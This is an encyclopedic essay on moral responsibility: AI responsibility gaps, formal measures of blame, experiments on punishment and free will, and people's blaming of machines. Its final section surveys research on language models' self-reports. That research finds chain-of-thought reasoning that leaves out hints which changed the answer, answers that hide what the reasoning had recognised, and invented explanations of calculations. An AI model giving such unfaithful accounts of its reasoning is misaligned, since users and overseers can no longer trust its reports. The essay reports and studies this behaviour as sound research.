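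The philosopher Dane Leigh Gogoshin has argued that a machine that reliably follows moral norms would be responsible enough to belong to the moral community. Vallor and Vierkant disagree because, although engineers can make a machine behave better, it doesn't understand the reasons for the change and so acquires no moral skill. The people who design, sell, use and regulate the machine can understand those reasons, and Vallor and Vierkant think these people should face blame and demands for answers.

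They often don't reach them, because blame works only on someone who is vulnerable to it. People who harm others risk shame, guilt and the loss of their friends' trust, and this gives them a reason to take more care. The injured person was vulnerable to them, and now they are vulnerable to the injured person. A machine feels none of this, and large organisations shield the people behind it. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap, and illustrate it with three versions of a medical mistake that leaves a patient permanently disabled:

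- A doctor misses the right diagnosis and honestly can't say why. She must still answer to the patient. His distress may make her more careful, perhaps by leading her to check more of her guesses with a colleague.
- The patient uploads his test results to an AI system, which gets the diagnosis wrong. A medical professional checks samples of the system's results, as one member of a team of engineers and data scientists. None of them has ever met the patient, and it isn't clear that any of them must answer to him.
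- One doctor invented the system, built it and is the only person who uses it. He can't explain the diagnosis either, but he is clearly the person who must answer for it.

The last two cases involve the same opaque technology, but only the second leaves the patient with nobody to turn to. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that opacity doesn't cause the gap. However, the inventor also had far more control than anyone on the team over how to build and test the system and whether to use it. A better test would be a family doctor who uses a system she bought. She has little control over how it works, but most patients would still expect her to answer for the diagnosis she gave them, which supports Vallor and Vierkant's conclusion.

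Their comparison with human self-knowledge is less convincing. The hiring manager didn't know why she was turning the applicant down, but she knew she was doing it and could have stopped. The developer of the hiring program doesn't know that it is scoring this applicant. The experiments on stockings and photographs don't show that people are usually this ignorant of what they are doing. So AI does create an unusual problem of knowledge, but this needn't excuse the developer, who may still be able to foresee the kind of harm the program could cause.

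Vallor and Vierkant's example of an airline desk shows that vulnerability isn't enough either. An agent faces passengers whose flight the airline has cancelled. A decade ago she could have phoned someone and argued on their behalf. Now an automated system chooses their new flights, and she can only read out what is on her screen. She is fully exposed to the passengers' anger, but their anger is pointless and unfair because she can't change anything. She also loses the chance to do her job well.

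Vallor and Vierkant think AI makes such cases more common by splitting up tasks that one person used to do from beginning to end. They mention artists who show little shame when critics complain that their AI-generated images copy other people's work, but who would be mortified if they were caught copying by hand.

Vallor and Vierkant accept that none of this is unique to AI. Corporations and bureaucracies have long divided work among so many people that nobody seems responsible for the result, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further and argues that the responsibility gap is just this problem or the problem of whether groups can be responsible. Vallor and Vierkant don't offer a full solution, but their argument suggests that the rejected applicant needs someone at the firm who has to face him and has the power to reconsider his case.

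### Measuring each party's part

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed a simple measure of how much each person's contribution mattered when many people contributed to a harm. If someone's act was a cause of the outcome, her degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make her act decisive. If her act wasn't a cause, her degree is 0.

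Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote was decisive, since he would still have won 10 to 1 if one voter had switched sides. If five voters had switched, he would have won 6 to 5, and each remaining vote for him would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If he had won 6 to 5, k would be 0 and each of his six supporters would have a degree of responsibility of 1.

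The same method works for the hiring program. Suppose the developer didn't test it for bias, the firm didn't audit it, and the recruiter who used it didn't read the applicant's file. Their degrees of responsibility for his rejection depend on what would have prevented it:

| What would have prevented the rejection | Developer | Firm | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three taking care | 1 | 1 | 1 |
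| The developer taking care, or the firm and the recruiter both taking care | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nothing less than all three taking care | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the second row, an audit would have put a warning in the file, but the warning would have helped only if the recruiter had read it. The firm's failure to audit becomes decisive if one other thing changes, the recruiter's carelessness, so k is 1.

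The numbers needn't add up to 1, because they measure how close each party came to being decisive, not each party's share of a fixed total. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But it would be a poor measure of blame. If ten parties were careless and all ten would have had to take care to prevent the harm, each would get only 1/10, so a company could lower everyone's score by dividing the work among more people. Kiener would say that having careless colleagues is no excuse. Chockler and Halpern say that moral questions also depend on people's intentions and on what else they could have done, which their measure leaves out.

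The measure can also miss real differences. Suppose the recruiter could have prevented the rejection with help from either the developer or the firm, but nobody could have prevented it without the recruiter. All three then get 1/2, although only the recruiter was indispensable. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out this weakness and uses the Shapley value instead. If the three parties start taking care one after another, each party's Shapley value is the fraction of possible orders in which that party is the one who finally prevents the rejection. The recruiter does so in four of the six orders and the others in one each, so the recruiter gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each.

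Neither measure depends on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what she knew before she acted. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

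Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, builds knowledge into responsibility itself. On his definition, a person who did *a* is responsible for an outcome O if *a* caused O and she could have done something else, *b*, such that, by her own estimate of the probabilities (Pr), one of these was true:

1. Pr(O if she does *a*) > Pr(O if she does *b*). She thought that *b* would make the outcome less likely.
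2. The two probabilities were equal, but Pr(*a* causes O) > Pr(*b* causes O). She thought that *b* would make it less likely that she was the one who caused it.

Beckers wanted a definition of responsibility that could apply to AI systems too, so he assumes that a program controls whatever it does when it runs correctly. His definition is at least as useful for thinking about developers. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 3% chance that her program will reject a particular sort of applicant because of race, and that testing would reduce the chance to 1%. She releases it untested, and it rejects someone for this reason. If her decision to skip the test caused the rejection, then by his definition she is responsible for it, even though she thought such a rejection very unlikely and couldn't have said whom the program would reject.

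The second condition rules out a developer's common excuse that if she hadn't sold the firm a biased program, a competitor would have sold it an equally biased one. Beckers considers a firing squad in which each member believes the prisoner will die whether or not he shoots. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody is responsible for the death, since each member could have avoided being a cause of it by not shooting. Likewise, the developer could have avoided being a cause of the discrimination by not selling the program.

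The definition is too lenient to a developer who has never thought about bias. She would believe that testing made no difference, so under the definition she wouldn't be responsible for what happened. Chockler and Halpern suggest that it may be better to ask what someone should have known. That standard would make her responsible, but it requires an answer to the dispute about when ignorance is culpable.

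## Experiments on blame, punishment and reward since 2002

Schlick and Smart justified blame by its effects on conduct, so their case depends partly on what blame actually does. Economists have measured some of these effects in games played for real money. Psychologists and philosophers have asked what people think determinism rules out, whether doubts about free will make people behave worse, and whom people blame when a machine causes harm.

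### Paying to punish free riders

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known of these games in 2002. Four students each received 20 tokens, which they could later exchange for money, and decided how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including anyone who had put in nothing. A player therefore earned more by keeping her tokens, whatever the others did. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens, but a player who kept all of hers while the other three contributed all of theirs earned 44.

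The students played six rounds of this game and six rounds of a version with punishment. In that version they saw what the others had contributed, and could then pay one token to take three tokens from another player. Fehr and Gächter changed the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Purely selfish players would never punish, because if a free rider contributed more after being punished, only the people in his later groups would benefit.

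Many players punished anyway. Sigmund reports in *Punish or perish?* that players initially contributed slightly over half their tokens without punishment and close to 60% with it. Contributions then fell without punishment and rose with it. In earlier experiments by the same two economists, between 53% and 75% of players without the option to punish gave nothing in the last round. When players could punish, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95%, depending on the treatment.

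The effect is not always so large. *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014), which used groups of twelve, found that punishment mainly kept contributions from falling. Over six rounds, average contributions rose only from 11.06 to 12.38 out of 20 with punishment, but fell from 10.98 to 2.98 without it.

Punishment also costs both sides money. Sigmund notes that players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment usually earned less on average in the rounds with punishment, although punishment should become rarer once most people cooperate. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* followed contributions over successive "generations" of players. Contributions stayed high when punishing someone cost one cent, but when it cost five cents, they had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations.

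Fehr and Gächter thought that people punished free riders out of anger. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* tested whether people instead punished to improve free riders' conduct. Players learned whether anyone had punished them only after all ten rounds, when it was too late to change what they did. They still punished each other and kept contributing, perhaps because they expected free riders to be punished.

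So people will punish without the purpose that Schlick and Smart gave punishment. This fits Kant's view that people want wrongdoers to get what they deserve, but it doesn't show that wrongdoers deserve it. The anger may not be very principled either. When other researchers made a minority of players immune to punishment, those players learned on average to stop contributing, but often kept punishing others.

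### Punishing people who contributed

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, but kept the groups together for ten rounds. In every city, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues called this *antisocial punishment*.

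It was rare in Boston and Melbourne. In some other cities, players punished high contributors as heavily as low ones, and the option to punish then did little or no good:

| City | Average contribution without punishment (out of 20) | Average contribution with punishment (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
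| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence for some of these was weak. It made no clear difference in the other five. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

Revenge probably explains much of this. Players never found out who had punished them, but they could guess that it was someone who had contributed more. Players who had lost tokens in one round were more likely to punish high contributors in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players may have resented people who made them look selfish, distrusted anyone who seemed too generous, or wanted to push a fairly generous player into giving even more.

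Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. The study compared only 16 groups of students, and their countries differed in many other ways, so it doesn't establish that better courts would make people punish more fairly.

Punishment can also enforce a harmful rule. The experiment in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* changed the usual game so that contributing lost money for both the contributor and the group. Players still contributed more when others could punish them, which left the group poorer. Many seem to have carried over the idea that a decent person contributes.

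These results matter for Vargas and McGeer, who justify the practice of blaming by the good it does overall. That justification may hold in Boston but not in Athens. Higher contributions are also not enough to support it, because Vargas wants blame to make people better at recognising moral reasons. A player who has come to see that free riding is unfair puts in the same number of tokens as one who is afraid of losing money. Experimenters can't tell the two apart in this game, except perhaps by removing the threat of punishment and seeing who keeps contributing. Most of the players who became immune to punishment did not keep contributing.

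### Rewarding people instead

People can also encourage cooperation by rewarding those who cooperate. Sigmund describes an experiment in which players alternated the shared project with rounds of a second game, where they could give money to another player. They could reward contributors, or withhold gifts from those who hadn't contributed, which cost nothing. Players then used costly punishment less and aimed it more accurately at free riders. Contributions rose considerably more than with punishment alone.

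David Rand and colleagues compared reward and punishment in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (2009). Players in stable groups could pay to reward each other, punish each other, or do either. Rewards kept contributions as high as punishment did, and left the players richer. When both were available, only rewarding people raised contributions. The players earned more partly because the researchers made each reward worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver. Praise and thanks may work like this in ordinary life, but a cash bonus usually costs an employer as much as it gives the employee.

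*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (2011), by Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange, combined the results of many cooperation experiments. On average, punishments raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards by 0.51, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Certainty and severity

Games played with tokens provide little evidence about crimes such as burglary, so criminologists have looked at what happens when the police or the courts change their practices. Daniel Nagin concluded in his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that a higher chance of being caught deters crime much more reliably than a longer sentence does.

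The economists David Lee and Justin McCrary tested whether more severe punishment deters crime. In Florida, the expected punishment for a serious crime rises sharply on an offender's eighteenth birthday, when he moves from the juvenile courts to the adult ones. If young men responded strongly to the threat of prison, their offending should drop suddenly at that age, but it fell by only about 2%. Perhaps they didn't know how much the penalties had changed, or gave little thought to anything so far ahead. Either would also make it harder for a legislature to deter crime by lengthening sentences.

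The evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime comes largely from policing. Randomised trials have found that crime falls when police concentrate on the few streets where most of it happens, and that it usually doesn't just move to nearby streets. But patrols also make crimes harder to commit, so fear of arrest may not explain the whole fall.

Hawaii's HOPE probation scheme was designed to make punishment certain, quick and mild. Probationers who failed a drug test or missed an appointment went to jail almost at once, typically for a few days. In a randomised trial, 21% of them were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. But researchers who tried similar schemes with more than 1,500 probationers in four other American states found no overall reduction in arrests. The certainty of punishment may well matter more than its severity,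 but it isn't enough by itself to reduce crime.

If this carries over to offices, the hiring manager's firm would do better to check a sample of files every month than to threaten a huge fine it almost never imposes.

None of this bears on desert, since punishing an innocent man could deter people too.

### What people think determinism rules out

Compatibilists and incompatibilists have both said that ordinary people share their view. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe tested this in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007). They described Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything, including every human decision, so each decision has to happen as it does. In Universe B, earlier events cause almost everything, but not human decisions. Over 90% of participants thought Universe B was more like our own.

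Nichols and Knobe then asked some participants whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for what he did. In this abstract version, 86% said no. Others read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. In this concrete version, 72% said that Bill was fully morally responsible.

The two answers conflict, since Bill can't be responsible if nobody in his universe is. Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill distorted people's judgment. In another experiment, 64% of participants thought that a rapist in Universe A could be fully responsible, but only 23% thought this of a tax cheat. In 2014, Adam Feltz and Florian Cova combined the results of many such experiments, which suggest that emotion has only a small effect.

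Eddy Nahmias and colleagues had already found more support for compatibilism in *Surveying Freedom* (2005). They described a supercomputer that uses all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world to deduce, twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, that he will rob a particular bank at a particular time, and he does. Asked to suppose that this was true, 76% of participants said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and 83% said he was to blame.

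Nahmias thinks that many people who seem to be incompatibilists have misunderstood determinism. He and Dylan Murray found that people who denied responsibility in a deterministic universe also tended to say that beliefs and wishes in that universe have no effect on what people do. This view is closer to fatalism than to determinism, and the phrase "has to happen" in Nichols and Knobe's description may contribute to the confusion.

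But apparent compatibilists make mistakes too. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues reported in 2020 that many participants don't really accept that the story is deterministic, and still assume that the character could have acted differently even if everything before his decision had been the same. Someone who blames Jeremy for this reason hasn't expressed a view on whether determinism and blame are compatible.

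These surveys are therefore poor evidence that either view is common sense. They do show that people's answers depend heavily on the wording, and that few people have a firm theory before they answer. Even a clear majority would not settle the dispute between van Inwagen and Lewis, which depends on arguments the participants had never considered. A majority would matter more to a philosopher who, like Schlick, claims only to describe what people ordinarily mean by responsibility.

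### Whether doubting free will changes conduct

Saul Smilansky feared that morality would suffer if people stopped believing in free will, while sceptics such as Pereboom hoped that people would become less vindictive. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published an experiment that seemed to support Smilansky's fear. Some students read a passage in which the biologist Francis Crick dismissed free will, and others read a passage from the same book that didn't mention it. They then did mental arithmetic on a computer, having been told that because of a fault the answer would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read the passage dismissing free will let the answer appear more often. In a second experiment, students who had read statements denying free will were also more willing to cheat.

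Similar experiments followed, in which psychologists reported that doubts about free will made people more aggressive, less helpful and more prejudiced, but also less keen on retribution. Other teams then repeated the experiments and often found no effect. Monroe and colleagues, for instance, reported in 2017 that weakening people's belief in free will did not change their moral behaviour, whom they blamed or how they punished.

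*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The passages and statements changed beliefs only a little, on average lowering belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations and raising belief in determinism by 0.17. The change in belief in free will was smaller when researchers measured it at the end of the session.

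The effects on conduct mostly disappeared on closer analysis. Across 23 experiments, antisocial behaviour rose by 0.33 standard deviations on average, but the large effects came from small experiments, and larger ones tended to find no effect. This pattern would be expected if researchers publish small experiments only when the results are striking. After two different corrections for this problem, the estimated effect was zero. Genschow and colleagues found no reliable effect on cheating or punishment either. Only four of the cheating results came from experiments that had clearly changed people's beliefs, and three of those four were from Vohs and Schooler's own article.

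There is no good evidence that reading an attack on free will makes people behave worse or punish less. Genschow and colleagues point out that this isn't evidence that deeper doubts would be harmless. A short text that barely changes anyone's mind can't show how people would live if they had rejected free will for years. The texts also strengthened belief in fate and weakened belief in a mind separate from the body, so even a clear effect on conduct would have been hard to interpret. Nobody in these experiments had to consider Pereboom's proposal, which gives up only basic desert.

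### Blaming machines

Matthias and Sparrow argued that a machine can do harm for which nobody is responsible. But ordinary people seem willing to assign responsibility for such harm, sometimes to the machine itself.

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants about accidents in cars with two drivers, one in charge and one who could step in to correct an error. In some versions a person drove and a machine supervised, and in others the machine drove and the person supervised. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the person more than the machine.

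If real jurors react the same way, they may treat a manufacturer leniently whenever the human driver was also at fault. But we can't tell from the experiment how much blame the machine or its maker deserves. Participants might have blamed the machine less because they didn't think of it as something that can be careless, which would leave open whether its engineers were careless.

In two studies with 3,559 participants, reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish automated agents that had caused harm, even though they didn't credit them with mental states. Participants also doubted that punishing the agents would deter anything or give them what they deserved, and were unwilling to let them own assets, which they would need to pay a fine. This looks like the anger that drives people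 to punish free riders, directed at something they don't believe can learn from punishment or deserve it. The wording may also partly explain the result, since people given a scale for punishing a robot may use it to say that somebody ought to do something about the robot.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen used Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants in the United States, Japan and Germany were fairly willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible. They also blamed the people involved less than they would have if no autonomous system had taken part. This supports Danaher's prediction that people will still want retribution when a machine has done the harm. It gives less support to Sparrow's argument that the machine can't be responsible, though people's willingness to blame it doesn't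 prove him wrong. People's tendency to partly excuse the humans is more worrying, because a commander or a company could exploit it.

When someone uses a language model to write a text, people also have to decide how much credit or blame the user deserves. Brian Earp and colleagues studied this in *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024), with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave the user more credit for a beneficial text if the model had been trained on the user's own earlier writing than if it was a standard model. But the type of model mostly made no difference to how much they blamed the user for a harmful text. People seem to think that users must contribute something of their own to a text to earn praise for it, but not to deserve blame. This asymmetry may be reasonable, because a user can be careless even when the model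 does all the writing.

All these studies ask people to judge imaginary cases, and blaming someone on a questionnaire has no consequences for the participant. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, reports how people actually behaved. Participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they could hand the reporting to a machine and only set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest. They didn't have to tell the machine to lie, and many apparently found it easier to ask for profit than to state a false number. The experiment can't show how much blame they deserve, but they knew what they stood to gain and they chose the goal, so they would find it hard to blame the machine for the lie.

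## How far language models can predict and report their own behaviour, since 2022

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people have been able to give a language model a task and then ask it why it did what it did. The answer is usually fluent and sounds reasonable. Researchers have tested whether such answers are true. Some of their tests adapt the experiments that psychologists ran on shoppers and on people choosing photographs, while others could not be run on a person.

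### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a long calculation that uses billions of fixed numbers, its *weights*. Developers set these numbers during training, by adjusting them over and over until the model is good at predicting the next piece of a text. The weights then normally stay the same while people use the model. To answer a question, a computer repeats four steps:

1. It splits the text so far into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers.
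2. It passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, which combine them with each other and with the weights. The numbers that the layers produce along the way are the model's *activations*.
3. It uses the last layer's results to give a probability to every token that could come next. After "The cat sat on the", for example, "mat" might get 60% and "sofa" 10%.
4. It picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

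In the fourth step, the computer usually draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would write "sofa" about one time in ten. Engineers can make it always pick the most probable token instead by setting the "temperature" to zero.

Language models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where the answer should always be the same. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines reported, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

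The differences come from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 would still leave 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of its additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects every later token. Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that the order no longer depended on how busy the server was, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured how answers also vary with hardware, software and numerical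 precision.

Neither kind of variation is evidence against determinism. Computers usually produce "random" draws by applying a fixed procedure to a starting number. Someone who knew that number, and everything else the server was doing, could in principle rerun the calculation and get the same answer.

A model would still be hard to predict if engineers removed both kinds of variation, because nobody can follow the calculation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that models learn their own strategies during training, spread over the billions of computations behind each word, and that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. Developers can still predict a good deal, as Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch. They know, for example, that a model will normally answer an English question in English, but the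 surest way to find out how it will answer a new and difficult question is to run it.

### Whether stated reasons match real causes

Many models now write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before giving a final answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that this reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. They added cues to questions, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. According to *Lie to Me* (Young 2026), the cues changed the answers of models at the time, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention the cues.

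In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two newer models trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and measured how often the reasoning mentioned a hint that had influenced the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training led models to exploit hints more, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

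Young then tested 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where the answer changed to match the hint, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 70% of the time. The rate ranged from 40% for the worst model to 90% for the best, and it depended heavily on the kind of hint:

| Hint in the question | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
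|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

These percentages depend a lot on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints in this study, about twice the rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the standard for acknowledging them was looser, and the model may have changed. A second way of scoring the same reasoning raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. Even the best model failed to acknowledge some hints that had changed its answer.

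In a rough keyword count, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint about 88% of the time, while the answers shown to users mentioned it about 29% of the time. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it 93% of the time in its reasoning and never in its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. The answers may instead omit the hint because short answers leave out most of the working, though a user who reads only the answer is still misled.

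These studies put the hints in the question itself. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 open-weight models were less likely to state that they were tailoring an answer to a user's preferences when those preferences came from retrieved material such as emails.

Researchers have also found false reasoning in answers to ordinary questions, with nothing planted in them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 advanced models thousands of pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash usually denied that the Ajay River in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, arguing that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it also answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts.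 In one of these, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument sounds plausible on its own, so the contradiction is apparent only when the two answers are compared.

The rate of such contradictions ranged from 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model acknowledged only a quarter of Anthropic's hints. The two results are compatible because Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among all their questions, whereas Anthropic looked only at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that models first lean towards "yes" or "no" and then produce an argument to fit. They found traces of this leaning in the activations before the reasoning began, but they accept that the contradictions might instead arise because a question's wording affects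 which facts a model recalls.

In a few cases, researchers have compared a model's explanation with the calculation it performed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the total, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three other models also add in an unfamiliar way, representing numbers as points on a spiral and adding them by something like turning the hands of a clock.

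Haiku's explanation would have been a good one if a schoolchild had given it. The model presumably learned it from texts in which people explain how they add.

### Predicting its own answers

A model might still have some access to itself that an outside observer lacks. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by asking models about answers they hadn't yet given. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its answer to a question would be, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. They then asked the model the question separately and compared its answer with the prediction.

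Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Training on examples of its own behaviour raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 33% to 49%. The researchers also trained other models on the same examples, to test whether an outside observer could predict a model's behaviour as well as the model itself could. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match.

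Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out its answer internally and then report a feature of it. That would be a little like Lloyd's method of forecasting a decision by running a copy of the person who makes it. The models could predict only their short, simple answers, not longer outputs such as stories, and the training didn't help them with related tasks.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that a model may predict itself better than another model does merely because the two are so different. They therefore included pairs of nearly identical models, trained in the same way from different random starting points. They measured what a model had learned about grammar by comparing the probabilities it gave to the correct and incorrect versions of a sentence. They also asked it directly which version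 was better English.

The 21 models that Song and colleagues tested answered questions about language well. But a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected, given how similar it was to the other models. If it had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues didn't train the models to predict their own behaviour, so their result is compatible with Binder's. Together, the studies suggest that models can learn to predict some simple features of their own answers, but don't normally use any special access to their own probabilities when asked about language.

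### Detecting inserted concepts

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's activations when he asked it about a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented bread. He then told the model that a researcher might insert a "thought" into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

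At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an inserted thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to detect anything. It also reported the insertion before it had written anything that could have revealed the word. The inserted patterns didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the reports. Lindsey called the ability highly unreliable and warned that the model may have made up the rest of what it said, such as its description of how the thought felt.

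In another experiment he inserted a random word, such as "bread", as if it were the model's own answer, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. If he had also inserted the pattern for that word into the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it invented a reason the word had come to mind.

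Several groups repeated and extended the first experiment in 2026, mostly on open-weight models, since outsiders can't alter the activations of closed ones. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that several of these models could detect changes to their activations. Google's Gemma model lacked this ability before its developers trained it to act as an assistant, and claimed to detect a change about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another model gained the ability when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

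Macar and colleagues also weakened Gemma's learned tendency to refuse requests, because they suspected that the same training had taught it to deny having thoughts. Gemma's detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, and its false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. The model apparently had information that its training had made it less likely to report.

It is less clear what the models are detecting. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something was inserted without being able to tell what it was. Results also vary with the wording of the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection to the prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 75% to 38% but raised another's.

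Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models merely react to anything unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a topic. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often classed these trials as inserted thoughts. Even with "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models couldn't tell altered activations from altered text.

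Singh and colleagues think that real introspection requires a model to represent its states as its own. A simple rule could often be right without meeting this requirement, for example by printing "something has altered my activations" whenever certain numbers got too high. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) takes a more favourable view, because models process information about their internal states and regulate how they express it before they answer. Such a rule may be good enough for someone who only wants accurate reports, but it would be a poor substitute for someone who wants the model to explain itself.

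Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open-weight models in ways that had less to do with recognisable concepts, then asked the models whether anything had changed. None did better than chance over more than 78,000 measurements. But a simple statistical test on the activations of two of the models detected the change with 75% and 96% accuracy, and a model that Ferrara trained for the task nearly always answered correctly. One model without this training always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but expressed less confidence in it after an alteration.

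This may not contradict Lindsey and Macar, because Ferrara's models were much smaller than most of theirs, and Lindsey had found that random patterns were harder to detect than meaningful ones. But models can also miss inserted states that aren't trivial. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes inserting a pattern associated with pain, which changed the model's behaviour, but the model's rate of reporting it was almost never higher than in comparison trials.

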